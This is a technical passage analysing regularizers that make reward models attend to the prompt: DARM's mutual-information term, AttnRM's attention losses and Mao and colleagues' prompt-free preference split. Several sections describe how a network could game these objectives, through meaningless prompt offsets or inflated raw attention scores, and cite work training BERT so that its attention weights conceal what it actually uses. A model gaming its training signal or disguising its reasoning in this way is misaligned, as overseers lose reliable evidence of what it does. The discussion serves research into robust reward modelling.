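The definition also requires the prompts to come from P(x | y), the distribution of prompts that could have led to this response. Sordoni, Dziri and colleagues (2021) face the same requirement with images and dialogue in *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning*, and note that such samples are usually hard to obtain. One of their workarounds is to draw alternatives at random and give more weight to those that fit the conditioning variable. For reward models, Mao and colleagues similarly weight random prompts by how probable the two responses would be under each.

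With long responses, accurate weights make H(X | Y) practically zero again. Suppose a response has 50 tokens, each on average half as likely under a random prompt as under the original prompt. The random prompt then gets a weight about 10¹⁵ times smaller, and a million such prompts would together have about a billionth of the original prompt's weight.

The alternative is to pair prompts and responses independently. This gives the term plenty of variation, but most of the resulting pairs are off topic. Most existing reward models already give these very low scores, which doesn't help them rank two on-topic responses. Swapped prompts that change one requirement, such as the reader's age or the permitted length, would test this more useful ability. In *RRM*, Liu and colleagues also combine prompts with responses from other examples, but use the results as additional preference data.

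### A contrastive estimate and its ceiling

Sordoni and colleagues prove a lower bound that can serve as an estimate of the term. Let x₁ be the prompt under which response y received the score r, and let x₂ to x_K be alternatives drawn from the same conditional distribution. Then

I(X; R | Y) ≥ average of log [ e^φ(x₁, r, y) / ( (1/K) · Σₖ e^φ(xₖ, r, y) ) ].

The function φ, called the critic, rates how well a prompt would explain the score. The formula is like a guessing game in which a player sees a response, its score and K prompts, and must pick the prompt that produced the score. If every prompt would give the same score, the critic rates them all equally, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If the score identifies the prompt with certainty, the ratio approaches K.

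The ratio cannot exceed K, because the numerator is also one of the K positive terms in the sum. The estimate is therefore at most log K, which is 3 bits for 8 prompts and 6 bits for 64. Measuring 20 bits would take about a million prompts per response.

The critic does not have to be a separate network. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that when the conditional probability of the output is known, its logarithm is an optimal critic. With Gaussian noise this gives φ(xₖ, r, y) = −(r − r(xₖ, y))² / (2s²), which requires only the reward model's own scores. The main drawback is the extra computation, since every response used in the term needs K scores instead of one.

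The estimate falls short of the true value even when log K is large enough. For example, if two prompts are equally likely and the score always reveals which one was used, the true value is 1 bit. With K = 2, the randomly drawn alternative matches the original prompt half the time, and the formula gives 0.5 bits. With K = 4 it gives 0.78, and with K = 64 it gives 0.99. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that, for this reason, the unconditional version of this formula, known as InfoNCE, should not be used to estimate mutual information. The formula can still work as a regularizer, because training only requires finding which changes would increase the information. But developers can't compare values obtained with different K, or treat a value as the amount of context a model uses.

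Hand-picked prompts can also make the estimate too high. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) shows that when the alternatives do not come from the right distribution, the estimate may be neither a lower nor an upper bound. Suppose questions and commands are equally common and a score reveals only which kind the prompt is, so the true mutual information is 1 bit. If the three alternatives are always of the other kind, the critic picks the right prompt every time and the formula gives log 4, or 2 bits.

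*Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) proves that an unrestricted choice of alternatives can invalidate the bound, while a restricted class preserves it. Intuitively, it is safer to pick prompts that are harder to tell from the original, because they make the sum in the denominator larger and the estimate smaller. Prompts that differ from the original in a single requirement tend to do this, unless the score already separates them.

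### Two prompts and two responses

A small example shows what the term rewards. Two prompts ask for an explanation of tides, one for a child and one for an oceanographer. There are two responses, one simple and one technical. The prompts are equally likely, as are the responses, and either response can appear with either prompt. The table compares three noise-free scores.

| Score | Child: simple / technical | Oceanographer: simple / technical | I(X; R \| Y) | Preferred response |
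|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response only | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 bits | Technical for both |
| 1 for a match, 0 otherwise | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 bit | Simple for the child, technical for the oceanographer |
| Response only, plus an offset of 0 or 5 | 0 / 1 | 5 / 6 | 1 bit | Technical for both |

The matching score gives each response 1 under one prompt and 0 under the other. Given only the response, the two scores are equally likely, and knowing the prompt as well determines which is correct.

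The offset produces the same value without improving the model. A simple response now gets 0 or 5 with equal probability, and the prompt again determines which. But the technical response scores 1 higher whoever is asking, as it did without the offset, so the child still gets the explanation meant for the oceanographer.

Changing λ can't solve this. The Bradley–Terry loss ignores the offset, so for any λ above zero the network can lower its total loss by spreading the offsets further apart, based on something as trivial as the prompt's first word. Learning which explanation suits which reader is harder, and the regularizer rewards it no more, although doing so may also reduce the Bradley–Terry loss.

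Similarly, the term doesn't penalize a bonus that depends only on the response. A length bonus g(y) is the same under every prompt, so adding it to the reward leaves I(X; R | Y) unchanged, however large it is. The DARM abstract describes reduced reliance on response-only features. If this were the whole objective, that reduction would have to come about indirectly. For example, once prompt-dependent features have widened the reward gap on a pair, that pair contributes less gradient toward strengthening a length bonus.

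### Measuring the preference instead of the score

Both limitations come from measuring one response's score at a time. What matters for ranking is which of two responses the model prefers. Let W be that preference label, given both responses. The corresponding quantity is

I(X; W | Y₁, Y₂) = H(W | Y₁, Y₂) − H(W | X, Y₁, Y₂).

Suppose the higher-scoring response always wins. Under the matching score, the simple response wins for the child and the technical one wins for the oceanographer. Without the prompt, either label is equally likely, so the prompt provides 1 bit of information about the label. Under the response-only score with an offset, the technical response wins for both readers, so the prompt provides 0 bits. The offset cancels out of the reward gap and can no longer satisfy the term.

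The label is also easier to work with. A Bradley–Terry model already supplies its probability, so there is no need for a critic or added noise. For K equally weighted prompts, let pₖ = σ( r(xₖ, y₁) − r(xₖ, y₂) ) be the probability that the first response wins under prompt k, and let p̄ be the average of these probabilities. The information is

J = h(p̄) − average of h(pₖ),

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If all the probabilities agree, J is zero. It can't exceed 1 bit, because the label has only two values, so the log K ceiling stops being a serious constraint. A small sample of prompts still tends to underestimate the information across all prompts. Poole and colleagues offer a check for this, an upper bound that leaves the original prompt out of the average.

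J depends on the size of the gaps because it uses probabilities instead of definite winners. In the tides example, the matching score gives gaps of 1 and −1, so the simple response wins with probability 0.731 for the child and 0.269 for the oceanographer. J is then 0.16 bits, whereas it would be 0.72 bits with gaps of 3 and −3.

Unlike the score-based term, J responds to artefacts. Suppose the simple response is longer and receives a length bonus of 3. The gaps of 1 and −1 become 4 and 2, so the simple response is very likely to win for both readers, and J falls from 0.16 to 0.03 bits. Training to raise J therefore directly encourages a smaller bonus. Developers who keep a score-based term could get part of this benefit by first subtracting the average score of the two responses, which removes the offset.

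### Dependence is not correct use

Mutual information measures whether the prompt changes the reward model's preferences, regardless of whether the change is an improvement. A reward model that prefers the technical explanation for the child and the simple one for the oceanographer has the same J as one that gets both right. Where annotators have labelled a pair, the Bradley–Terry loss penalises the wrong preference. Pairs under swapped prompts usually have no labels, and the regularizer does not favour the correct preference over the reverse.

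One possible repair is to use the reward itself as the critic, so that the loss falls when a response scores higher under its own prompt than under the alternatives. This gives the dependence a direction, but only towards relevance. With independently drawn prompts, the best score is

r(x, y) = log [ P(y | x) / P(y) ] + g(y),

where g(y) can be any function of the response. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, which is high when a response is much more common with this prompt than in general.

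Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, show why this can miss quality. They analyse the same contrast from the other side, keeping the context fixed and drawing the rejected responses from other contexts. In their simplified model, each response has a topic and is either correct or incorrect, and the proportion of correct responses is the same for every topic and context, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator of the ratio. This leaves only how strongly the topic goes with the context, plus an offset that depends only on the prompt, so a correct and an incorrect answer on the same topic get the same score.

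Li and colleagues trained a small scoring layer on top of a frozen vision-language model, with an image and a request as the context and a caption as the response. When every rejected caption came from another image, the layer reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse than the untrained model on Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark of preferences about images and text. It scored only 22.4% on the benchmark's safety and bias items, where length has a strong influence. They attribute the decline to a shortcut based on length and style. Training on captions with altered details, such as a fence changed from red to blue, transferred much better to the benchmark.

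This is evidence about mismatch training alone. DARM adds its term to a loss that already includes human preferences, which can teach the model to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, something mismatch training leaves out. Still, the result shows that a model can separate matching from mismatching contexts almost perfectly and judge quality poorly, so success on the regularizer's own task is weak evidence that the reward model is good.

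The wording of the prompt raises a similar difficulty. "Explain tides" and "Could you explain tides, please?" should lead to the same preference, but if both appear among the alternatives, the term favours a model that treats them differently. Randomly swapped prompts will seldom be paraphrases, but they differ in length, language and punctuation, and the network can use any of these to vary its scores. According to its abstract, DARM preserves sensitivity to the context and also improves "robustness to contextual variation". Those aims are compatible only if the model responds to changes in what the user wants and ignores changes in how the user phrases it. The mutual information term captures this distinction only if the prompts are chosen to reflect it.

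The objective can also disturb preferences that ought to hold under every prompt. Suppose the model prefers a coherent response to a garbled one with probability 0.95 under the original prompt. With one swapped prompt, J is zero if that probability stays at 0.95, 0.21 bits if it falls to 0.5, and 0.71 bits if it falls to 0.05. The objective therefore gives the largest reward when the model strongly prefers the garbled response under the swapped prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't penalize this because the pair has no label under that prompt.

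### Choosing the weight and the data

Labels under both prompts would change the balance between the Bradley–Terry loss and J. Suppose annotators chose the same response under two prompts, and the model has the same gap g in both cases. Moving the gaps slightly apart, to g + δ and g − δ, raises the average Bradley–Terry loss by about ½ · p(1 − p) · δ², where p = σ(g). It raises J by the same amount, if J is in nats. A weight λ below 1 therefore keeps the shared preference stable under small disturbances, while a weight above 1 starts to drive the gaps apart. With labels under only one of the prompts, there is no such safe range, because the gap under the other can move without raising the Bradley–Terry loss.

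Maximising the information at all may also be a mistake. If two prompts call for opposite choices in 10% of pairs and for the same choice in the rest, a perfect judge has an average J of 0.1 bits. Pushing the average towards 1 bit would damage its judgements on most of the other 90%. A developer could instead penalise only a shortfall, with a term such as λ · max(0, m − J), where J is the average over a batch and m is an estimate of how much the preferences ought to vary. Estimating m would require human judgements of the same responses under different prompts, at least for a sample.

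The choice of swapped prompts can handle the problem of wording. A developer could write several paraphrases of each request and use them with the opposite sign:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss − λ · J(different requests) + μ · J(paraphrases),

where μ is a second positive weight. The last term penalises a preference that changes when only the phrasing does. For pairs in which one response is better under any reasonable prompt, the developer could leave out the middle term. DARM's diagnosis suggests the opposite emphasis, because those are the pairs that teach neglect. But applying the term to them directly would ask the model to change preferences that are already right. It makes more sense to apply it to pairs in which the prompt should decide, and let what the model learns there compete with the response-only features.

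Finding those pairs requires knowing something about which preferences depend on the prompt, and a developer who knows this may not need the regularizer. Pitis and colleagues' fine-tuned model, for example, learned from labelled examples alone to reverse its preferences. A conditional mutual information term is most useful when such labels are scarce, but its errors are also hardest to notice then. A test set that could catch them would need both pairs whose preference should reverse with the prompt and pairs whose preference should stay the same, because a model that reversed every preference would score perfectly on the reversals alone.

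## Training the reward model to attend to the prompt (AttnRM)

AttnRM changes how the reward model processes a text, whereas a mutual information term acts on the model's output scores. Dou and colleagues add two loss terms that increase the model's attention to the parts of the prompt that matter for judging the response. The method works on ordinary preference pairs and needs no swapped prompts or new human labels.

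In a transformer, the type of network behind these models, each attention layer updates a token's representation with a weighted average of "value" vectors computed from that token and the ones before it. The layer computes the weights by comparing the token's "query" vector with the "key" vector of each of these tokens and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

### From relevant segments to a loss

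AttnRM first requires labels for which parts of the context are relevant. Dou and colleagues labelled the ten segments of each context longer than 300 tokens, as in their analysis of where relevant text falls. For each segment, a language model called the verifier (GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) received the full context, both responses and the segment, and answered yes or no on whether the segment was relevant.

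A reward model computes its score from the last token's representation, so AttnRM targets the attention from that token to the relevant ones. In layer l, relevant token i gets a raw score

a(l, i) = q · kᵢ / √d,

where q is the last token's query, kᵢ is token i's key and d is the length of both vectors. Averaging over layers gives one number aᵢ for each token. With n relevant tokens, the strength S and disparity D are

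S = (1/n) · Σᵢ aᵢ and D = √( (1/n) · Σᵢ (aᵢ − S)² ).

These are the mean and the standard deviation of the tokens' scores. The full objective is

loss = Bradley–Terry loss − 0.5 · S̄ + 0.2 · D̄,

where the bars mean an average over the chosen and rejected responses.

Dou and colleagues added the disparity term because the network tended to raise S by giving very high scores to a few tokens, possibly tokens useful only on the training data. The two coefficients prevent this when there are enough relevant tokens. If all scores start equal, raising one by t increases the S term by 0.5 · t/n and the D penalty by 0.2 · t · √(n − 1)/n. The added penalty exceeds the gain once n reaches 8, and a single segment has about 30 tokens.

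Both responses get the same bonus for attention to the prompt, so the new terms don't favour either one. As with DARM, the model has to learn from the Bradley–Terry loss how to use the prompt.

### A loophole in the formula

The strength term uses raw scores, but the network uses normalised weights. Within one layer, the weight on token i is

wᵢ = e^(aᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(aⱼ),

where the sum covers every token in the text. Adding 10 to all the raw scores multiplies the numerator and the denominator by e^10, so the weights and the reward stay the same. Yet S rises by 10 and D doesn't change, which lowers the loss by 5. For comparison, a model with no preferences has a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.693. Llama models rotate each key according to its position, so a perfectly constant addition is difficult, but the network could probably come close.

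It is unclear from Dou and colleagues' paper whether they optimised raw or normalised attention scores. The introduction describes normalised attention, but the definition uses the raw score, as does the pseudocode in the appendix. The size of the coefficient suggests they used raw scores. Normalised weights add up to at most 1, so their average over 30 tokens would be at most 1/30, and the strength term could then lower the loss by at most 0.017.

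The printed equations also contain two apparent slips. The formula for disparity sums the scores over layers without dividing by the number of layers. As written, with 32 layers and every score equal to a, the disparity would be 31·|a| instead of zero, and the penalty would far outweigh the strength bonus. The pseudocode reverses the signs of both terms, so gradient descent would lower the strength and raise the disparity.

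Normalised attention did change, whatever the code optimised. On a sample from RMB, a reward model benchmark, Dou and colleagues found that the context's share of the attention, averaged over layers, rose from about 13% with standard training to 33% with AttnRM. The response's share rose from 12% to 15%. Both increases came from the special markers that open and divide the text, whose share fell from 75% to 52%. Adding a constant to every score can't produce that change, so the loophole explains at most part of what the network learned.

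### Accuracy and policy results

All the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B. Dou and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF and tested them on four other sets of preference data: WebGPT, which compares answers researched on the web, the Reddit-based SHP, and the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of RMB. AttnRM raised average accuracy from 58.80% to 60.74%. It gained 1.6 to 2.4 points on each set, but reached only 53.97% on SHP, not far above guessing. WARM, a baseline that averages the weights of several reward models, reached an average of 60.05%, and combining it with AttnRM gave 60.90%.

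They then trained policies on the rewards and had GPT-4o compare their responses on 100 prompts per task. The table compares the AttnRM policy with one trained with a standard reward model. The last column leaves out ties.

| Task | Win | Tie | Loss | Wins among decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 36% | 44% | 20% | 64% |
| Helpfulness | 38% | 40% | 22% | 63% |
| Summarisation | 62% | 9% | 29% | 68% |

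The margin is largest on summarisation, where the source text matters most, as we would expect if AttnRM made the reward model use the prompt more. But much of the difference between tasks comes from summarisation having fewer ties. When ties are excluded, the advantage on summarisation is only slightly greater than on the other tasks. GPT-4o was also told to assess the potential harm of the summaries, but not whether they were faithful to the source.

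With 100 prompts, only the summarisation result is clearly beyond chance, and the other two are borderline. AttnRM also won more often than it lost against WARM and against LSAM, which adjusts training to the estimated quality of the data, but none of those six leads is statistically significant at the 5% level. On summarisation, for example, AttnRM beat WARM by 47% to 42%.

Each ablation removes one component and again compares the resulting policy with the standard one. The results pool two sets of 100 prompts, either from HH-RLHF or from other datasets. The figures are wins among decided comparisons.

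| Version of AttnRM | HH-RLHF prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, GPT-4o as verifier | 63.8% | 65.1% |
| Full method, Llama as verifier | 62.6% | 62.8% |
| No verifier (whole context counts as relevant) | 57.5% | 62.8% |
| No disparity term | 56.1% | 62.0% |
| No strength term | 54.7% | 54.1% |

The order is sensible, and removing the strength term hurts most. However, each figure rests on only 73 to 116 decided comparisons, so its standard error is about 5 or 6 points, which is too large to show that the verifier or the disparity term helps. A more informative control would have raised attention to the segments the verifier rejected. If that worked equally well, the benefit would have little to do with relevance.

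Of the strength coefficients tested, 0.5 gave the best results. At the extremes, 0.01 and 2, the policy won 55% to 58% of decided comparisons. Dou and colleagues warn that too high a coefficient makes the reward model give too little weight to response quality, which can make the resulting policy worse than one trained the standard way.

### Whether attention shows use

AttnRM's assumption that low attention to the context is a sign of neglect is doubtful, because in a left-to-right transformer, information about the prompt can reach the last token indirectly. The response tokens come after the prompt, so their representations can include relevant information from it. The marker between context and response can also hold a summary of the context, and it received about a third of the standard model's attention. Some of what AttnRM changed may therefore be the route this information takes to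 the last token.

Dou and colleagues also argue that the reward model attends more to the context when it judges correctly. Their figure divides the context into ten segments whose shares of attention add up to about 1 for both correct and incorrect judgements, so it shows where in the context the attention went but not how much the context received overall. The last segment got about 20% of this attention when the model was wrong and 16% when it was right.

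Researchers have disputed for years whether attention explains a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could yield the same prediction. One reason is that moving attention between two tokens with the same value vector doesn't change the output. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) proves more generally that different attention patterns can give identical outputs under a condition on the rank of the value matrix.

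A model can be deliberately trained so that its attention weights don't reflect which tokens it uses. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, an earlier language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews that each had an unrelated sentence attached. A penalty cut the largest share of attention on the review from 96.2% to about 0.001%, but accuracy stayed above 90%. With the review deleted, accuracy was 50.4%. Some of their simpler models compensated for low attention by enlarging the representations of the penalised words. A network trained to raise its attention to the prompt could presumably do the reverse, shrinking the prompt tokens' value vectors until the extra attention had no effect.

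Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. They found alternative attention weights that preserved the predictions, but those weights did badly on a simple diagnostic test, so finding them did not show that the original weights were uninformative. According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), Serrano and Smith found in 2019 that removing the most heavily weighted token often left the prediction unchanged, although such tokens generally mattered more than those with the lowest weights.

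More recent work on language models suggests that attention is informative but that a plain average loses much of the information. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tried to use attention to predict how deleting parts of a text would change a model's output. Each layer contains many attention "heads", which compute separate weights. Averaging over all heads worked quite poorly for Phi-3.5-mini. Learning how much to count each head worked about as well as methods that delete text many times for every example, including on a version of Llama-3.1-8B. AttnRM's strength term is a plain average over layers, so it also rewards attention in places where attention may be a poor indicator of whether the model uses the text.

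The disparity term raises a different doubt. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that attention better reflects the importance of inputs when the weights are more diverse. The result comes from text classifiers, many of them older than transformers, but it fits the intuition that a few words, such as "for a child", can deserve most of the attention in a segment.

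### Evidence from changing attention

For AttnRM to work, changing attention has to be useful, but attention doesn't have to be a faithful explanation of what the model does. Several experiments support the idea that changing attention is useful. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) describes a method that increases attention to chosen parts of the prompt during generation, but only when the model's own attention to them is too low. The method improved instruction following in seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) adds a fixed amount to the raw scores of the instruction tokens in every head, which is closer to AttnRM's strength term. Because nothing is added to the other tokens' scores, the normalised weights change.

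Other attempts to steer attention had side effects or did not help. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that steering attention back to the user's text partly restored a model's ability to retrieve facts from it, but with side effects. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the raw attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. Attention to them rose by 16% to 24%, but retrieval of context did not improve in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and a 3-billion-parameter one showed early signs of harm. Those words carry little content, so the result is mainly a reason not to treat a rise in attention as a success in itself.

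All of these experiments altered finished models, whereas AttnRM changes attention during training, when the rest of the network can adapt to use the change or cancel it. A closer precedent is *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021), which trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another while attending to words that people had marked as relevant. Accuracy improved by 0.4 points on the standard test set and 0.79 on a harder subset, and it also rose on data unlike the training set.

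*Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) applied a related idea to reward models. A small teacher model reads both responses together, and an extra loss pulls the reward model's attention maps towards the teacher's. Because the maps are normalised, adding a constant to every raw attention score does not reduce this loss. Average accuracy on RMB and RewardBench rose from 64.83% to 68.08%. Zang also ran something like the control missing from AttnRM, using a teacher that had not been trained to compare sentences. This lowered the resulting policy's win rate against the standard one by 5.4 points on average, which suggests that where the attention goes matters. But the maps in the extra loss let tokens attend to later tokens and to the other response, which the reward model cannot do when it scores. The benefit must therefore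 come from changes to the network that computes the maps, not from those attention patterns themselves.

The most direct evidence that AttnRM uses the prompt more comes from the two hand-edited dialogues on which the standard model did badly. After the edit to the plant-based diet dialogue, AttnRM's score for the old response fell from 2.89 to 1.57. In the laptop dialogue, its score for the gaming machines rose only from 1.37 to 1.41, while the standard model's rose a lot. Both results are better than the standard model's, but a different prompt-only offset could explain some or all of the improvement. Dou and colleagues report the masking experiment and the preference reversals on RPR only for the standard model. Running AttnRM on RPR would show whether the extra attention changes which response it scores higher.

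## Separating the part of the reward that does not depend on the prompt

DARM and AttnRM add loss terms that push a reward model to use the prompt more. Mao and colleagues instead keep the loss unchanged and choose which preference pairs to train on next by estimating how strongly the model would prefer one response to another without knowing the prompt. The method keeps the original human labels and needs no second reward model.

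### Two parts of a reward gap

Mao and colleagues assume that a score is the sum of two parts, r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y). The prompt-free part, r₂, is the same whatever the prompt, and the prompt-related part, r₁, is everything else. Preferences depend only on reward gaps, so the method works with the gap between two responses, which splits in the same way:

gap(x) = u(x) + d.

Here d is the prompt-free gap, a single number for each pair of responses, and u(x) is the prompt-related gap, which changes with the prompt. Mao and colleagues describe d as the preference the model would have if the prompt were unknown, and u(x) as what the prompt adds to it. A reward offset that depends only on the prompt cancels in the gap before the split, so it can't be mistaken for prompt dependence, as it could be with a score-based information term.

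Any value of d satisfies this equation if u(x) makes up the difference, so the split needs another rule. Mao and colleagues point out that one such rule, averaging the scores over prompts, may not reflect the model's preference between the responses. For example, suppose the gap is 4 under one prompt and −1.5 under two others, all equally likely. The average gap is 0.33, which favours the first response, but the model's average probability of choosing that response is only 45%, because a large gap can't raise a probability above 1.

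### Conditions on the split

Mao and colleagues therefore define the split through preference labels. Each label in the table is a random variable that equals 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses.

| Label | What it represents | Probability that the first response wins |
|---|---|---|
| W | The model's preference | σ(gap(x)) |
| W̃ | The model's preference with the prompt unknown | Average of σ(gap(x)) over plausible prompts |
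| Z | The prompt-related part | σ(u(x)) |
| Z̃ | The prompt-free part | σ(d) |

The split has to meet two conditions:

I(Z; W̃) = 0 and I(Z̃; W̃) = I(Z̃; W).

The condition on Z requires the prompt-related part to contain no information about what the model would prefer without the prompt. The condition on Z̃ keeps information about the prompt out of the prompt-free part. If Z̃ contained any, it could contain more information about the model's actual preference, W, than about W̃.

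A useless split also meets both conditions. If u(x) is plus infinity and d is minus infinity for every pair, then Z is always 1 and Z̃ is always 0. Constants carry no information, so every term in the two conditions is zero. The entropy H(Z) is also zero in this split, so Mao and colleagues exclude it by choosing the split that maximises H(Z) subject to the two conditions.

Two theorems turn this into a simple calculation. One shows that the condition on Z̃ holds whenever the prompt-free reward depends only on the response. In that case σ(d) is the same for every prompt, so it makes no difference whether the other label uses the actual prompt or an average over prompts. The other theorem shows that, for any reward model with bounded scores, an optimal split comes from choosing d so that

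average of σ(gap(x) − d) over plausible prompts = 1/2.

Under this rule, the prompt-related part favours neither response until the prompt is specified. For every pair of responses, Z is equally likely to take either value, whichever response the model prefers overall, so Z is independent of W̃ and has maximum entropy.

The proof shows that the rule is optimal, but not that it is the only optimum. The entropy and mutual information are calculated over the whole dataset, so deviations on different pairs can cancel out. If W̃ has the same probability for two pairs, the average of σ(u(x)) could be 0.3 for one and 0.7 for the other, and the conditions would still hold with H(Z) at 1 bit. Making the average 1/2 for every pair is the natural choice, but the conditions don't require it.

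The prompt-free gaps also cannot always be written as differences between response scores. Suppose the gaps between responses A and B under three prompts are 4, −1.5 and −1.5, and those between B and C are −1.5, 4 and −1.5. The gaps between A and C are then 2.5, 2.5 and −3. The rule gives d = −0.43 for A against B, −0.43 for B against C, and 1.43 for A against C. Without the prompt, the model ranks B above A, C above B, and A above C, a cycle that no response-only score r₂(y) can reproduce. The training method still works because it uses only the value of d for each pair, but r₂ is not always a real component of the score.

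### A worked case and the binary search

If two responses have gaps of 3, 1 and −1 under three equally weighted prompts, the rule gives d = 1 and leaves prompt-related gaps of 2, 0 and −2. Their logistic values are 0.881, 0.5 and 0.119, which average 1/2 as required. The prompt-free part of the reward is therefore 1 higher for the first response. The second prompt adds nothing to this difference, and the third subtracts 2, which reverses the preference.

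Raising d lowers every term in the average, so the average crosses 1/2 exactly once and a binary search can find the crossing. If all the model's scores lie within 4 points of each other, d must be between −4 and 4. The search starts at the midpoint, d = 0, which gives an average of 0.651. This is too high, so d must be positive. The next midpoint, 2, gives 0.349, which is too low, and then 1 gives exactly 1/2. Twenty halvings would narrow the original interval to a width of less than 0.00001. The search reuses the same gaps, so it takes almost no computation once the model has scored the responses.

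Here d equals the average gap because the gaps are symmetric around 1. For the earlier gaps of 4, −1.5 and −1.5, the rule gives d = −0.43, so the second response ranks higher, as it does under the average probability.

### Which prompts count as plausible

The rule averages over P(x | y₁, y₂), the distribution of prompts that could have led to both responses. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so Mao and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

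P(x | y₁, y₂) = P(x) · P(y₁, y₂ | x) / P(y₁, y₂).

Developers draw prompts from the dataset, then weight each one by the probability that it would produce the two responses. If both responses explain tides, "What causes tides?" gets a high weight and "How do I boil an egg?" gets almost none. The weights don't depend on the reward model, so developers need to compute them only once per dataset. If a known language model generated the responses, it can be used to calculate the probabilities. For data such as SHP, whose responses came from Reddit users, developers have to approximate the probabilities.

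Accurate weights can defeat the purpose of the split. In the earlier calculation for DARM, a random prompt was about 10¹⁵ times less likely than the original to produce a 50-token response, so for two such responses the factor is about 10³⁰. The original prompt then has practically all the weight, and the rule reduces to σ(gap(x) − d) = 1/2, which gives d = gap(x). The whole preference counts as prompt-free even if the model used the prompt perfectly. Selecting pairs with a small d would then be the same as selecting pairs with a small reward gap, which is the existing approach Mao and colleagues want to improve on.

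More even weights avoid this collapse, but d still depends on them. If the gap is 3 under the original prompt and 0 under all the sampled ones, d is 2.8 when the original prompt has 90% of the weight, 1.5 when it has half, and 0.2 when it has 10%. The absolute size of d therefore means little unless we know the weights. Comparisons between pairs are safer if the weights are about equally concentrated for each pair.

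Random sampling also yields mostly off-topic prompts. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, includes a procedure that could supply better prompts. Given a response, a language model writes a realistic request for which that response would be the best fit. The request must imply the preferred style through a situation or a type of user, without naming it. Each request also gets a score from 1 to 10 for how effectively it favours the intended response.

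A developer could write one such request for each response in a pair. A good reward model would then produce reward gaps of opposite sign for the two requests, and if the gaps were similar in size, d would be close to zero. A large d would suggest a bias towards one of the responses. However, these requests would not be samples from P(x | y₁, y₂), and the method wouldn't work for pairs with a garbled response, because no realistic request would make that response the better one.

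Scoring responses under all these prompts takes the most computation. The reward model changes during training, so its gaps need recalculating whenever a pair comes up. With ten sampled prompts, each pair requires 20 forward passes. An ordinary update on the pair takes the equivalent of about six, since a backward pass requires roughly as much computation as two forward passes. Screening a pair would therefore take about three times as much computation as training on it, and the pairs set aside produce no update. Screening is still practical at moderate scale. Mao and colleagues trained each reward model within 12 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

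### Using the split to choose training pairs

Below, the first response in each pair is the one the annotator chose. The value of d is positive when the model's response-only preference agrees with the annotator and negative when it favours the rejected response. Mao and colleagues want training to make prompt-related gaps large and keep prompt-free gaps close to zero.

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the sum of these two parts, u(x) + d, so an update on a pair raises the sum without determining which part grows. If d is negative, growth in either part helps, because the model either learns to use the prompt or loses some of its bias against the chosen response. If d is already large and positive, the update may strengthen an existing bias.

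Two pairs that the model orders correctly, each with a gap of 1, have the same Bradley–Terry loss even if the gaps arise differently. Suppose the first has d = −1 and u(x) = 2, so the effect of the prompt outweighs a bias towards the rejected response. The second has d = 3 and u(x) = −2, so the model is right only because of its bias towards the chosen response. The method prioritizes the first pair and is likely to postpone the second. The drawback is that the prompt shifts the second pair's gap in the wrong direction, which an update on that pair might have corrected.

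At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of pairs, calculates their prompt-free gaps, and finds the boundary that best divides these values into two clusters. The boundary from a single batch is noisy, so the algorithm uses a moving average of recent boundaries as its threshold. It updates the reward model on the pairs below the threshold and returns the rest to the pool, where they may be drawn again and used in a later update. A limit on returns prevents pairs from circulating forever. The choice of clustering method and moving-average setting seems to matter little. With two options for each, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on SHP averaged between 70% and 72% on RewardBench.

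This is not a regularizer in the strict sense, since it adds no term to the loss. We can write its effect on one batch as

loss = average of wᵢ · (Bradley–Terry loss on pair i),

where wᵢ is 1 if the pair's prompt-free gap is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. Like a regularizer, the selection steers training towards some solutions over others that fit the data about as well, and it does so using a measure of how much the model's preferences depend on the prompt.

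No gradient passes through d, so the network can't lower its loss by making its preferences vary arbitrarily between prompts, which was the main danger with a mutual information term. Every update still comes from a comparison that a person made under the original prompt.

For the same reason, selection can only use evidence already in the data. The earlier length-only model had a best gap of log 4 on data where 80% of chosen responses were longer. As the model learns to prefer longer responses, pairs with a shorter chosen response get a lower d, so the algorithm selects them more often. If they made up half of the updates, the best gap for length alone would be zero. But if the chosen response were longer in every pair, no selection of pairs could show that length was the wrong criterion.

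The selection also postpones some pairs for which a large d is correct, such as those with one coherent and one garbled response. This probably does little harm if the model already orders them correctly by a wide margin, because their gradients are small. But the clustering is relative, so it divides every batch into lower and higher values even if none of its preferences are biased.

### Two datasets with a known bias

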